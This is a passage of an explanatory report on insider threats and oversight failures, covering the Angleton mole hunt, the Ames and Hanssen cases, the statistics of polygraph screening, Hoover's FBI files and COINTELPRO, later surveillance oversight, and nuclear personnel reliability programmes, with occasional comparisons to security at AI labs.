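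The theory was also very hard to disprove, because a new defector who supported Golitsyn was taken as confirming the plot, while one who contradicted him was assumed to have been sent by Moscow to do so. Clare Petty, one of Angleton's officers, applied the same kind of reasoning to his boss and came to believe that Angleton was either a fraud or a KGB agent.

Colby became director in 1973 and forced Angleton out in December 1974, as the *New York Times* exposed the CIA's spying on American citizens. Colby told Wise that he would have done it earlier but feared that Angleton would kill himself. The hunt therefore ended because a new director disliked it and a newspaper exposed an unrelated scandal. Accused officers had no procedure for ending it themselves. Angleton still spent part of the next six months at headquarters introducing his successors to Golitsyn, according to the CIA's *Of Moles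 and Molehunters*, by the retired officer Cleveland Cram. Cram also spent six years writing a 12-volume history of Angleton's staff for the agency, which the CIA kept secret, according to The Intercept (2018).

### Aldrich Ames passes two polygraphs

After Angleton, the CIA became more trusting of its own people. A presidential advisory board reported in 1986 that officers in the Soviet division could not "think the unthinkable", meaning that a colleague might be a spy. The reaction against Angleton probably contributed to this. In the late 1970s, the agency had also started randomly searching people as they left its buildings, but it dropped the searches because they were inconvenient.

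Both decisions helped Ames. He ran counterintelligence for Soviet operations, so it was his job to notice if Moscow had discovered the CIA's agents. In April 1985, short of money during a divorce, he offered the KGB secrets for $50,000. On 13 June he walked out of headquarters with five to seven pounds of documents in plastic bags, knowing that nobody would look inside. The documents identified more than ten of the CIA's and FBI's most important Soviet sources. These details come from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), which blames his treason and the agency's failures for the loss of almost all its Soviet agents, ten of whom the Soviets executed.

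A polygraph records heart rate and other physical responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner uses them to judge whether the person is lying. Ames took one in May 1986. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had ever tried to recruit him, and explained that the subject worried him because his work involved recruiting Soviets. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him, describing him as "bright [and] direct". FBI specialists who studied the charts in 1993 also saw signs that he had been deceptive about disclosing secrets.

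By the time of Ames's next test, in April 1991, investigators already wondered where his money came from. He showed deception when the examiner asked about hidden contacts with foreigners. The examiner stopped the test after several hours and told him to come back. Ames passed four days later with a different examiner. The first examiner wrote that he did not think Ames was a spy but was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

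That examiner did not have the results of a new background check, which the security office had sent off on the day of the first session. In that check, one of Ames's co-workers had said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy. The investigators had the results, but they treated the check and the passed polygraph together as "a clean bill of health" and put their inquiry on hold that autumn. The polygraph therefore did harm in 1991, because it led investigators to take good evidence against Ames less seriously.

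The polygraph had seemed more successful with Edward Lee Howard, a trainee whom the CIA dismissed in 1983 after he made damaging admissions during a test. But Howard already knew about operations in Moscow, and he became bitter and sold that information to the KGB. The CIA may well have been right to consider him unfit, but dismissing him so abruptly helped turn him into a spy.

### Bank records and a list of 198 names

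Suspicion alone did not lead investigators to Ames quickly. In 1988 the only investigator assigned to the lost agents began a year-long inquiry into another officer in Ames's division, who had trouble with polygraphs and was spending far more than his salary. The money came from his spouse's inheritance, but the CIA still removed him from sensitive work. In a related inquiry, the same investigator reviewed 90 people in one office and reported "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out.

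In November 1989, a colleague who knew both Ames and his wife offered a useful tip. Ames had seemed poor when he left for a posting in Rome and rich when he came back, and the colleague knew that Ames's wife's family was not wealthy. Public records showed that Ames's house had cost $540,000 and had no mortgage. But the investigator then left for two months' training, nobody replaced him, and his superiors gave him other leads when he returned.

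In 1991 the CIA and FBI formed a joint team, which listed the 198 employees who had had access to the lost cases and picked 29 for closer attention. The CIA members relied partly on "some kind of vibes" about colleagues, while the FBI members concentrated on access. Ames was on everyone's list, though some members suspected other people more.

The team obtained Ames's bank and credit card records in 1992. They showed about $1 million in wire transfers and more than $500,000 in cash deposits since 1985, many of which matched the dates of his lunches with a Soviet diplomat he was supposedly trying to recruit. Until then, a rich wife or smuggling could have explained his money. The FBI took over in 1993, tapped his telephone with a court's permission, searched his rubbish and house, and arrested him in February 1994.

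The CIA's overseers could not have pressed it to search faster, because nobody told them about the losses. *Aldrich Ames Spy Case* (Combest, 1995) reports that five members of the House Intelligence Committee asked the right questions during the search. The investigators had apparently never thought of informing the committee.

### Brian Kelley and Robert Hanssen

Ames's spying did not explain some of the losses, so the FBI kept looking for another mole. It decided early that the mole worked at the CIA and settled on Brian Kelley, a counterintelligence officer there, as its suspect. Kelley was innocent, and the real spy was Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had first sold secrets to the Soviets in 1979.

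Once the FBI suspected Kelley, it had trouble recognising evidence in his favour. It sent a man with a foreign accent to his door to warn him that he was about to be caught and should flee. Kelley reported the visit to his agency the next day, and he also passed a polygraph. The investigators still pursued him, questioned his family, and had him suspended from work for well over a year.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) calls the initial choice of suspect understandable, given what the FBI knew. The squad then became so committed to this suspect that it lost some objectivity. Several senior managers doubted his guilt, but they let the squad send the Justice Department a 70-page report that expressed no doubt and asked whether prosecutors could charge him. In all those years, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry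 into any of its own employees.

Hanssen was well placed to follow this. He spent most of his career in Soviet counterintelligence, and in 1999 he found the hunt for the spy who was in fact him in the FBI's computer system and learned the CIA suspect's name within a day. He had made thousands of searches for secrets he did not need, and regularly searched for his own name and address. The system could log these searches, but the FBI checked the logs only if someone had already made an accusation. The Inspector General concluded that an audit would have shown he was worth investigating. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, had reported unexplained cash in Hanssen's home, but a supervisor dismissed the concern.

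According to the Inspector General, the FBI "received information" in late 2000 that identified Hanssen. Journalists later reported that the FBI had paid a former KGB officer about $7 million for Moscow's file on the mole, which included a recording of his voice. Agents expected the voice to be Kelley's but recognised it as Hanssen's. They arrested Hanssen in February 2001, and the FBI later cleared Kelley.

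Ames and Hanssen both worked in counterintelligence, which gave them better access and some idea of where the search for spies was heading. A lab that hires counterintelligence staff has to watch them at least as closely as its engineers.

### The arithmetic of rare spies

Ames's examiners may have been careless, but even a careful examiner would struggle when spies are so rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. It assumes a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth-teller nine times out of ten. This assumption is generous, because the median index in laboratory studies was 0.86 and the Council expected real screening to be less accurate.

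If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the 10 spies, it also flags 1,598 of the 9,990 innocent employees, or 16% of them.

chance that a flagged person is a spy = 8 ÷ (8 + 1,598) ≈ 0.5%, or about 1 in 200

Examiners can raise the threshold for flagging someone so that the test flags only 39 innocent people, but it then catches just two of the ten spies. About one flagged person in 20 would be a spy.

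This table gives a smaller example, a company of 3,000 people with two spies. The first row uses the National Research Council's rates, and the rates in the other rows are assumptions, not measurements of any real product.

| Share of spies flagged | Share of innocent people flagged | Spies flagged on average | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
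| 80% | 16% | 1.6 | About 480 | About 1 in 300 |
| 100% | 16% | 2 | About 480 | About 1 in 240 |
| 80% | 1% | 1.6 | About 30 | About 1 in 20 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.8 | About 3 | About 3 in 8 |

Reducing false alarms greatly improves the odds that a flagged person is guilty, while catching every spy hardly changes them. Software that used AI to read access logs could plausibly reduce false alarms, since it would track what people did rather than how nervous they were. If it performed as well as the last row of the table, a flag would be a serious reason to look at someone, though that person would still probably be innocent. A flagged person would have an even chance of being guilty only if the software wrongly flagged no more than about one in 1,700 innocent employees.

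These figures assume that everyone is tested once, but monitoring software runs all the time. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent staff each working day, it would raise about 750 false alarms a year, many of them probably about the same few people with unusual jobs. The company would also struggle to measure how well the software detected spies, because two spies are far too few to estimate a detection rate, and the company might not even know there were two. The Intercept (2022) reports growing evidence that another major American spy of the 1980s, besides Howard, Ames and Hanssen, was never caught.

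Starting from a known loss helps much more. Suppose that one of the 198 people with access to the CIA's lost cases was the spy, and that all of them took the National Research Council's hypothetical test. It would flag about 32 innocent people and have a four-in-five chance of flagging the spy, so about one flagged person in 40 would be guilty. A flag would still be poor evidence, but five times better than one from testing 10,000 people whom nobody has reason to suspect.

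### Deterrence and second looks

A test can also be useful because people fear it. Ames said he might not have started spying in 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph the next year. Hanssen, whom the FBI never polygraphed, said he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. Convicted spies have reasons to blame weak security, but the National Research Council also thought that polygraphs probably deter some wrongdoing and lead some people to confess.

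This effect depends on people believing that the test works, whether or not it does, so an agency has a reason to exaggerate its accuracy. Its own officials may then believe the exaggeration, as the investigators who relaxed about Ames in 1991 seem to have done. Passing the test in 1986 had also made Ames more confident. Hanssen thought that having to disclose his finances would have deterred him most, which suggests that an employer can get much of the same deterrence by checking records.

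Defenders of screening also point out that a flag need not lead to punishment if it only starts an inquiry. The National Research Council recommended this approach for any agency that insisted on using polygraphs. Doctors similarly follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one, but no such second test exists for the polygraph. Inquiries also take time and can do harm. The CIA officer with the inheritance lost access to sensitive work despite having an innocent explanation, and no company could properly investigate 480 people.

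After Ames's arrest, FBI managers proposed random polygraphs for their national security staff. The bureau's leaders refused, largely because of a reasonable worry about false positives, but they did not use the computer logs instead. After Hanssen's arrest, the FBI made polygraphs part of its five-yearly checks, and in 2025 it used them to look for leakers. By contrast, the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, cut the number of employees covered by its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

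Flagging someone as a suspect does less damage if somebody outside the investigation can see how weak the evidence is. Kelley didn't have that protection, because the FBI didn't tell the Justice Department about the gaps and setbacks in its case. The department's inspector general therefore recommended that the department's criminal lawyers take full part in a counterintelligence investigation as soon as it focuses on a particular person.

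## J. Edgar Hoover's files and the Church Committee

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI from 1924 until his death in May 1972, and any of the eight presidents he served could have dismissed him. While looking for spies and Communists, his agents also learned about politicians' affairs, friendships and private deals. Presidents and members of Congress therefore had to supervise a man who might know their secrets. The FBI set up its domestic intelligence work in 1936, and Congress did not substantially investigate it until 1975, according to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). This Senate committee, led by Frank Church of Idaho, uncovered much of what the public now knows about Hoover's methods.

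### The Official and Confidential files

Hoover kept a set of files marked "Official and Confidential" in his offices, apart from the FBI's central records. In February 1975 Attorney General Edward Levi told a House subcommittee that there were 164 such files. Forty-eight dealt with public figures, including presidents and 17 members of Congress. Others contained ordinary papers on policy and staff.

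After Hoover died, his secretary, Helen Gandy, destroyed his "Personal and Confidential" files. She testified that they contained only private letters, but nobody can check that now. FBI inspectors looked into what had happened to the files in Hoover's office, and the bureau sent their findings to the Church Committee in July 1975.

The best-documented use of the FBI's information was to serve presidents. The Church Committee found that every president from Franklin Roosevelt to Richard Nixon had received political intelligence from the bureau.

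| President | Examples of what the FBI did |
|---|---|
| Roosevelt | Filed the names of people who sent telegrams opposing his defence policy |
| Truman | Reported on unions' negotiating plans and journalists' publishing plans |
| Eisenhower | Reported on the social contacts of Eleanor Roosevelt and a Supreme Court justice with foreign officials |
| Kennedy | Tapped the telephones of a congressional aide, several officials and a law firm |
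| Johnson | Searched its files for information on the staff of his 1964 opponent, and reported on politics at his own party's convention |
| Nixon | Tapped officials and journalists, and passed on political and personal gossip |

These favours gave Hoover a hold over the presidents who had asked for them, since they could hardly expose the FBI without exposing themselves. In 1971 William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's domestic intelligence work and had fallen out with Hoover, warned a Justice Department official that Hoover might use the records of Nixon's wiretaps against the president. The records soon ended up in a White House safe. That October, Nixon's taping system recorded him discussing how to make Hoover retire. Nixon worried that he was dealing with "a man who will pull down the temple with him, including me". He left Hoover in his job. The tape shows that Nixon was afraid of Hoover,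 but it doesn't show that Hoover had threatened him.

A security chief at an AI lab could gain the same kind of hold over a chief executive by quietly finding out which employees had talked to a journalist.

The evidence about President Kennedy is more ambiguous. In early 1962 the FBI discovered that Judith Campbell, who often telephoned him, was also in contact with a Mafia boss. Hoover told Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, and had lunch with the president on 22 March. The last call with Campbell in the White House logs took place a few hours later. No record exists of what Hoover and the president said at lunch. A conscientious security officer would also have warned the president, but even a well-meant warning would have shown him how much Hoover knew.

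Sullivan later claimed that Hoover used such discoveries to gain influence in Congress. He said that if agents found something embarrassing about a senator, Hoover would send someone to assure him that the FBI would keep it quiet, and the senator would understand the implied threat. Sullivan was well placed to know this, but Hoover had forced him out, which gave him a motive to discredit Hoover. There is little written proof that Hoover explicitly threatened members of Congress, but this doesn't show whether he did, since his messengers could have made the threats in person.

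The files show the FBI managing its overseers by gentler means than blackmail. In 1966 Senator Edward Long was investigating government eavesdropping. Hoover's aide Cartha DeLoach met him and got him to agree to leave the FBI alone. DeLoach then reported in a memo, without mentioning blackmail, that the bureau had "neutralized the threat of being embarrassed".

### COINTELPRO and Martin Luther King

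Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI ran secret programmes called COINTELPRO, short for counterintelligence program, against five targets: the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, white supremacists, Black activists and the student left. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) calls the name a misnomer for domestic covert action. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and friendships, spread false rumours that activists were informants, and contacted employers to get people fired. Headquarters approved more than 2,000 such actions. According to EBSCO, when the Black Panther Party and another Black organisation, SNCC, discussed merging in 1968, the FBI engineered a rift between them.

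Some targets were dangerous. Members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered civil rights workers, and a few student radicals planted bombs. But police can investigate and arrest people for those crimes, whereas COINTELPRO mostly punished people without charging them. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) concluded that the FBI had disrupted and discredited lawful political activity, although the FBI said it was preventing violence. The loyalty boards of the 1940s had notified suspects by letter, but COINTELPRO's targets had no recourse because they did not know who was acting against them.

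The FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King began as a security investigation. In 1962 the FBI opened a case on his organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, because it suspected that two Communist associates were advising him, according to the National Archives' *JFK Assassination Records*. FBI informants said that one of them, Stanley Levison, had helped manage the Communist Party's secret finances in the early 1950s, which was a fair reason to ask some questions. But King's organisation refused to employ Communists or their sympathisers, Levison denied ever joining the Party, and the FBI never substantiated its charges, according to The New York Review of Books.

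The FBI nevertheless expanded its surveillance. Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on King in October 1963. Some people suspect that he did so partly because Hoover knew so much about President Kennedy, but this is conjecture. Agents also hid microphones in King's hotel rooms and recorded his sex life. The recordings had nothing to do with Soviet influence, but FBI officials offered them to journalists and described them to politicians and church leaders.

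In November 1964, shortly before King received the Nobel Peace Prize, the FBI sent him a tape and an anonymous note. EBSCO describes this as a threat to publish the material unless he killed himself. The note did not use the word suicide, but it told him there was only one thing left for him to do, which King and his advisers took to mean killing himself. The original suspicion about Levison had given the FBI access to King's private life, and Hoover kept using that access after the FBI had failed to substantiate the suspicion.

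### The CIA's Operation CHAOS

The CIA began a similar but smaller effort in August 1967. Operation CHAOS, run by James Angleton's counterintelligence staff, searched for foreign money or direction behind the protests against the Vietnam War. CIA analysts repeatedly told Presidents Johnson and Nixon that they had found no significant foreign control, but the White House kept asking them to look harder.

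When the CIA closed CHAOS in 1974, the program had files on about 7,200 American citizens and an index of some 300,000 names of people and organisations, according to the Rockefeller Commission, which President Gerald Ford set up to investigate the agency. The law that created the CIA in 1947 gave it no internal security role, and the Church Committee concluded that CHAOS had violated that law.

CHAOS also shows that this kind of abuse did not require someone like Hoover. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, does not seem to have wanted leverage over anyone. Two presidents would not accept that American students might oppose a war without foreign help, and he went along with them. In 1969 he sent Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, a study of American students, even as he warned him that it went beyond the CIA's charter and would embarrass everyone if it leaked.

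### Why oversight failed for so long

Presidents were best able to stop Hoover, but they also wanted his reports the most. Many in Congress preferred not to know. In 1956 Senator Leverett Saltonstall, who sat on committees that supervised the CIA, said that its officials were willing to answer questions but that he would rather not have some of the information. John Rooney, who chaired the House subcommittee that handled the FBI's budget, admired Hoover and usually gave him everything he asked for. The House Appropriations Committee also borrowed FBI agents as investigators.

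Hoover had no fixed term. In theory this made him easy to remove, but it also meant that no president had to decide by a set date whether to keep him, so each could leave the risk of removing him to the next president. The compulsory retirement age of 70 should have forced a decision, but Johnson exempted Hoover from it in 1964.

The overseers also lacked the information they needed. Hoover told Eisenhower's cabinet and some attorneys general about parts of the programmes against Communists and the Klan, but apparently told nobody outside the FBI about the ones against Black activists and students. In a memo of 19 July 1966, now among the Church Committee's exhibits, Sullivan wrote that "black bag jobs", the bureau's name for secret burglaries, were "clearly illegal". He also explained the FBI's "Do Not File" procedure. Agents kept the paperwork out of the indexed records, so that a search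 of the central files for a court or a committee would find nothing.

Francis Biddle, Hoover's superior as attorney general in the 1940s, did not think the FBI could safely keep what he called its "virtual freedom from control". The Church Committee recalled his warning about the bureau's ten million personal files when it opened its FBI hearings. Biddle had warned about the problem instead of fixing it, even though he had held the one office with direct authority over Hoover.

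### From the Media burglary to the Church Committee

On the night of 8 March 1971, eight antiwar activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and stole more than a thousand documents. They mailed copies to journalists and to two members of Congress, Senator George McGovern and Representative Parren Mitchell, who both returned theirs to the FBI. *The Washington Post* published its copies, although the attorney general asked it not to.

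One of the stolen papers contained the word COINTELPRO without explaining it. Hoover shut down the centralised programme within weeks and said the FBI would decide on future operations case by case. The FBI never caught the burglars. More documents came out through lawsuits by the NBC reporter Carl Stern, the Socialist Workers Party and others, according to Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO*.

Hoover, whom politicians had feared, died the next year. Watergate then made politicians much less willing to trust a president who invoked national security, since Nixon had tried to use the CIA to obstruct the FBI's investigation of his campaign's burglars. He resigned in August 1974. That December Seymour Hersh exposed CHAOS in *The New York Times*, and a month later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to create the Church Committee.

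The committee could issue subpoenas and had a large staff. It took testimony in public and published many of the agencies' own documents, which were much harder to dismiss than a critic's accusations. But outsiders, not an official overseer, had started this chain of events by committing a crime. In the fifteen years before that, apparently no FBI employee had revealed COINTELPRO to the public.

### How the remedies held up

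The Senate made its intelligence committee permanent in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. The committees have subpoena power and staff with security clearances, but they still depend heavily on what the agencies disclose. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush's administration told only a few members of Congress about a programme of warrantless surveillance and barred them from discussing it with their staff. The CIA later searched computers that Senate staff were using to investigate the agency.

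The committees faced a smaller test in spring 2026, when the Senate committee's Republican and Democratic leaders asked the government to release a secret court opinion on surveillance within 15 days (The American Prospect, 2026). Laperruque (2026) complained in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the government was still withholding it at the end of October. The committees are a real improvement on Saltonstall's day, but their members can know about a problem without being able to tell the public.

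In 1976 Congress also limited future FBI directors to a single ten-year term. The limit has prevented another tenure as long as Hoover's. Robert Mueller, the longest-serving director since, stayed for twelve years, and only because Congress granted him an extension. But presidents can still remove a director before the ten years are up. President Clinton dismissed William Sessions in 1993 after an ethics inquiry, and President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017 while the FBI was investigating links between Trump's campaign and Russia. Christopher Wray resigned in January 2025, with more than two years left, after Trump had announced a replacement. Congress had worried about directors too powerful for presidents to control, and the limit doesn't protect against a director who is too eager to please the president.

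Levi's guidelines had the quickest effect. From 1976, agents needed specific facts pointing to violence and lawbreaking before they could fully investigate a domestic group. The FBI had about 21,000 domestic security investigations open in mid-1973 and only a few hundred by the end of 1976, although much of the fall came before the guidelines took effect. But the guidelines were never law, so any attorney general can rewrite them, and several loosened them, in 1983, 2002 and 2008. Since 2008, agents have been able to open an "assessment" of someone, and even follow that person, without specific facts suggesting a crime.

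The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 is harder to undo. Officials who want to wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes must normally show a special court probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). Under this law, Robert Kennedy could not have approved the taps on King by himself. But the court usually hears only the government's side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser.

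Congress weakened the protection in 2008 with Section 702, which let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The collection includes messages to and from Americans, which FBI agents can search for without a warrant. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a group that wants a warrant requirement, lists baseless searches for protesters, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Hoover kept files on similar kinds of people. There is no evidence that anyone used these searches for blackmail, and many may have been careless rather than malicious.

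Congress tightened the rules for these searches in 2024. The FBI's count of them fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The 2024 figure is too low because agents had been using a filtering tool whose searches nobody counted, approved or audited. The surveillance court revealed this in March 2025. The Brennan Center cites press reports that the court's still-secret March 2026 opinion describes a similar tool at the FBI, and others at the CIA and the National Security Agency.

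### Overseers whom the president can dismiss

In 1978 Congress also created inspectors general, officials who investigate their own departments and report to Congress as well as to the department head. One of them wrote the review of the FBI's mistakes over Brian Kelley and Robert Hanssen. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law required. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals illegal but declined to reinstate the inspectors general, partly because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again.

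Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2004 to check the government's counterterrorism work, and placed it inside the president's office. In 2007 the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report, and one member, Lanny Davis, resigned in protest. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), Congress responded by making the board an independent agency, giving members six-year terms and deleting the line that said they served at the president's pleasure, but it did not explicitly bar the president from dismissing them.

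The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and needs three members to do most of its work. By 2017 it had shrunk to one voting member, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). It had four members in January 2025, before Trump removed the three Democrats and left one Republican, Beth Williams. Leaving seats empty can therefore disable an overseer, as dismissing its members can.

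Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The district court ruled in May 2025 that Congress had clearly meant to protect them, because a board that reviews the president's actions cannot do its job if he can dismiss its members at will. The D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling in July. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), its judges said that Congress must state any limit on dismissal explicitly, and that courts infer one only for bodies that decide cases. They also thought that shielding officials from the president cuts a link between those officials and the voters. This is a serious argument, since nobody elected the board, but voters can't judge secret surveillance that nobody independent has examined.

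Even an explicit limit on removal may no longer work. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of independent executive agencies (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices do not carry executive power, giving the courts and the Federal Reserve as examples (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The privacy board only reviews and advises, so its former members could argue that it has no executive power either. Their case was still before the appeals court in mid-November, when James urged the court to preserve the board's independence (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

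The board has kept publishing. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the board's staff praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might miss threats by searching for Americans' information too rarely. The staff may be right, and the board says it followed rules that its full membership adopted in 2024. But the staff's report came out just before Congress was due to vote on renewing the powers, and no Democrat was left on the board to dissent, so readers had no good way to tell whether the assessment was honest or just convenient.

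The chief justice chooses the surveillance court's judges from among federal judges, and the president cannot dismiss them. They have kept finding violations under presidents of both parties, and press reports say they did so again in March 2026. However, the executive branch decides when to declassify their opinions, so it can keep their criticism from the public for months.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, after losing much of its Democratic support because Trump chose a loyalist, Bill Pulte, to run the intelligence agencies temporarily. Court orders already in force allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. In late November, Congress was still debating whether to renew the law before newly elected members took their seats, and whether the FBI should need a warrant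 to search the collected data for information about Americans. If a warrant were required, a judge whom neither the FBI nor the president can dismiss would decide whether to allow each search.

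## Personnel reliability and the two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The controls on American nuclear weapons are the best evidence that an organisation can guard against dangerous insiders without helping one faction against another. They depend much less on any one person's honesty than the oversight of J. Edgar Hoover did, because his overseers relied heavily on what he chose to tell them. The military and the Energy Department vet the people who handle the weapons, and use locks and procedures that stop anyone from acting alone, however trusted. But none of these controls apply to the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

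### Who is covered and what officials examine

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets the rules for the armed forces' Personnel Reliability Program. The program covers people who could tamper with a weapon, launch it or let someone else reach it, including missile crews, submarine captains, the staff who handle launch codes and the crane operators who move warheads. It does not cover cooks and clerks on the same base. Commanders must keep the number of covered jobs to a minimum and review the list every year.

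At the end of 2016 the programme covered 10,603 people, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Another 36,464 Air Force guards came under a separate scheme for anyone who carries a gun on duty.

The Energy Department oversees the laboratories and plants that design, build and dismantle nuclear weapons. Its *Human Reliability Program* rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations, require vetting for staff and contractors who work with nuclear explosives or have access to large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Before nominating another job for the programme, a manager must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the vetting unnecessary, and must use those controls if practicable.

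Both programmes mainly assess whether someone can do the work safely. In the military, a certifying official, usually the commander, checks each candidate's clearance, personnel file and medical records and interviews the candidate in person. Investigators repeat the background check every five years, and colleagues must report any worrying behaviour in the meantime. The Energy Department repeats almost all of its checks every year, including random drug and alcohol tests and an interview with a psychologist. Anyone who takes five days' sick leave in a row must see a programme doctor or psychologist before returning to normal duties.

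Drinking, drugs, debt, dishonesty and some mental illnesses can disqualify a person. The military manual also lists facts that count in someone's favour, such as that their debts followed a divorce or a medical emergency. It forbids officials from holding sexual orientation against anyone, a practice that Eisenhower's 1953 order had encouraged.

Some of the criteria are much vaguer. The military requires "allegiance to the United States" and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". A certifying official who loses confidence in someone's reliability must remove that person, and the manual does not tie the loss of confidence to any particular act. The Energy Department's list of concerns includes hostility towards authority and "any unusual conduct". A vindictive superior could use any of these against a subordinate who asks awkward questions.

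### Removal and review

| | Military programme | Energy Department programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop someone's work | The certifying official | The supervisor, immediately |
| How long a suspension lasts | Up to three months, extendable to a year | Until officials resolve the concern; it is not in itself a reason to cut pay |
| Written reasons for permanent removal | Within 15 working days | With the site manager's decision |
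| Who reviews it | A superior, in every case | The manager again, or an administrative judge, if the person asks |
| Further steps | Vary by service | Either side can appeal to an under secretary, whose decision is final |

The military offers the weaker protection. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), the Army and Navy let people answer the charges in writing, and the Navy also lets them appeal against the superior's decision. The Air Force only lets them ask a higher authority to reconsider.

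An employee who challenges a site manager's decision at an Energy Department hearing can bring a lawyer, cross-examine witnesses and ask the judge for subpoenas. But the employee has to show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify an exception, and the judge must resolve any doubt against the employee. A separate office chooses the judge, which makes the review independent of the site manager. It isn't independent of the department's leaders, because the judge works for the department and they make the final decision.

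In May 2026 the Department of Energy tried to make dozens of regulations expire automatically unless officials renewed them (*Zero-Based Regulating*, 2026). The rules for the reliability programme would have expired after five years, but Part 708, which protects contractors' employees who report dangers and wrongdoing, would have expired after one. Without renewal, whistleblower protection would have ended four years before the vetting did. The department withdrew the measure on 9 July after receiving objections (Foley & Lardner, *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*, 2026), but a companion proposal with the same aim remained open.

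### How many people lost their certification

Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, published the military's annual figures for 1975 to 1990.

| Year | Share removed | Removed | People in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 4.3% | 5,128 | 119,625 |
| 1976 | 4.3% | 4,966 | 115,855 |
| 1977 | 4.2% | 4,973 | 118,988 |
| 1978 | 5.0% | 5,797 | 116,253 |
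| 1979 | 4.8% | 5,712 | 119,198 |
| 1980 | 4.7% | 5,327 | 114,028 |
| 1981 | 4.8% | 5,235 | 109,025 |
| 1982 | 4.9% | 5,210 | 105,288 |
| 1983 | 4.9% | 5,085 | 104,772 |
| 1984 | 3.6% | 3,766 | 103,832 |
| 1985 | 3.2% | 3,293 | 101,598 |
| 1986 | 2.6% | 2,531 | 97,693 |
| 1987 | 2.7% | 2,524 | 94,321 |
| 1988 | 2.8% | 2,294 | 82,736 |
| 1989 | 3.1% | 2,392 | 76,588 |
| 1990 | 2.9% | 1,900 | 66,510 |

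The military made 66,133 removals from nuclear weapons work in 16 years, or about 4% of the workforce a year. At that rate, a company with 5,000 staff would take about 200 people off sensitive work each year. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of the removals, mental or character traits for 20%, courts martial and similar misconduct for 16%, alcohol for 11% and negligence for 8%. Abrams thinks the rate fell mainly because the military introduced drug testing and a zero-tolerance policy in 1981.

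The remaining 15%, about 10,000 cases, were classified as poor attitude or lack of motivation. Most of these people were probably bored or resentful, but the statistics do not distinguish them from people who had begun to doubt the mission. Abrams infers from the figures for 1990 that at least 1,900 unstable people were working with nuclear weapons at any one time. That inference seems too strong, because careless and unmotivated people are not necessarily unstable.

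Some removals did not reflect a lasting danger. In early 2016 the Air Force reviewed 3,167 guards whom the programme had removed or rejected, and 2,628 of them (83%) regained their eligibility. According to GAO, the original reasons could include injuries that had since healed or conditions that were no longer disqualifying, such as performing worse at work after hypnosis. The Air Force was also short of qualified guards, which gave it a reason to be lenient. The other 539 had to retrain for different work or leave the service.

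### How the two-person rule and coded locks work

Under the military manual, people have access to a weapon if they have the opportunity to tamper with it. A mechanic does not count as having access while a certified colleague who could detect anything unauthorised is watching. The second person has to understand the work, because a guard who knows nothing about warheads could watch someone sabotage one without noticing. Two people whose background checks are both still pending cannot form a team.

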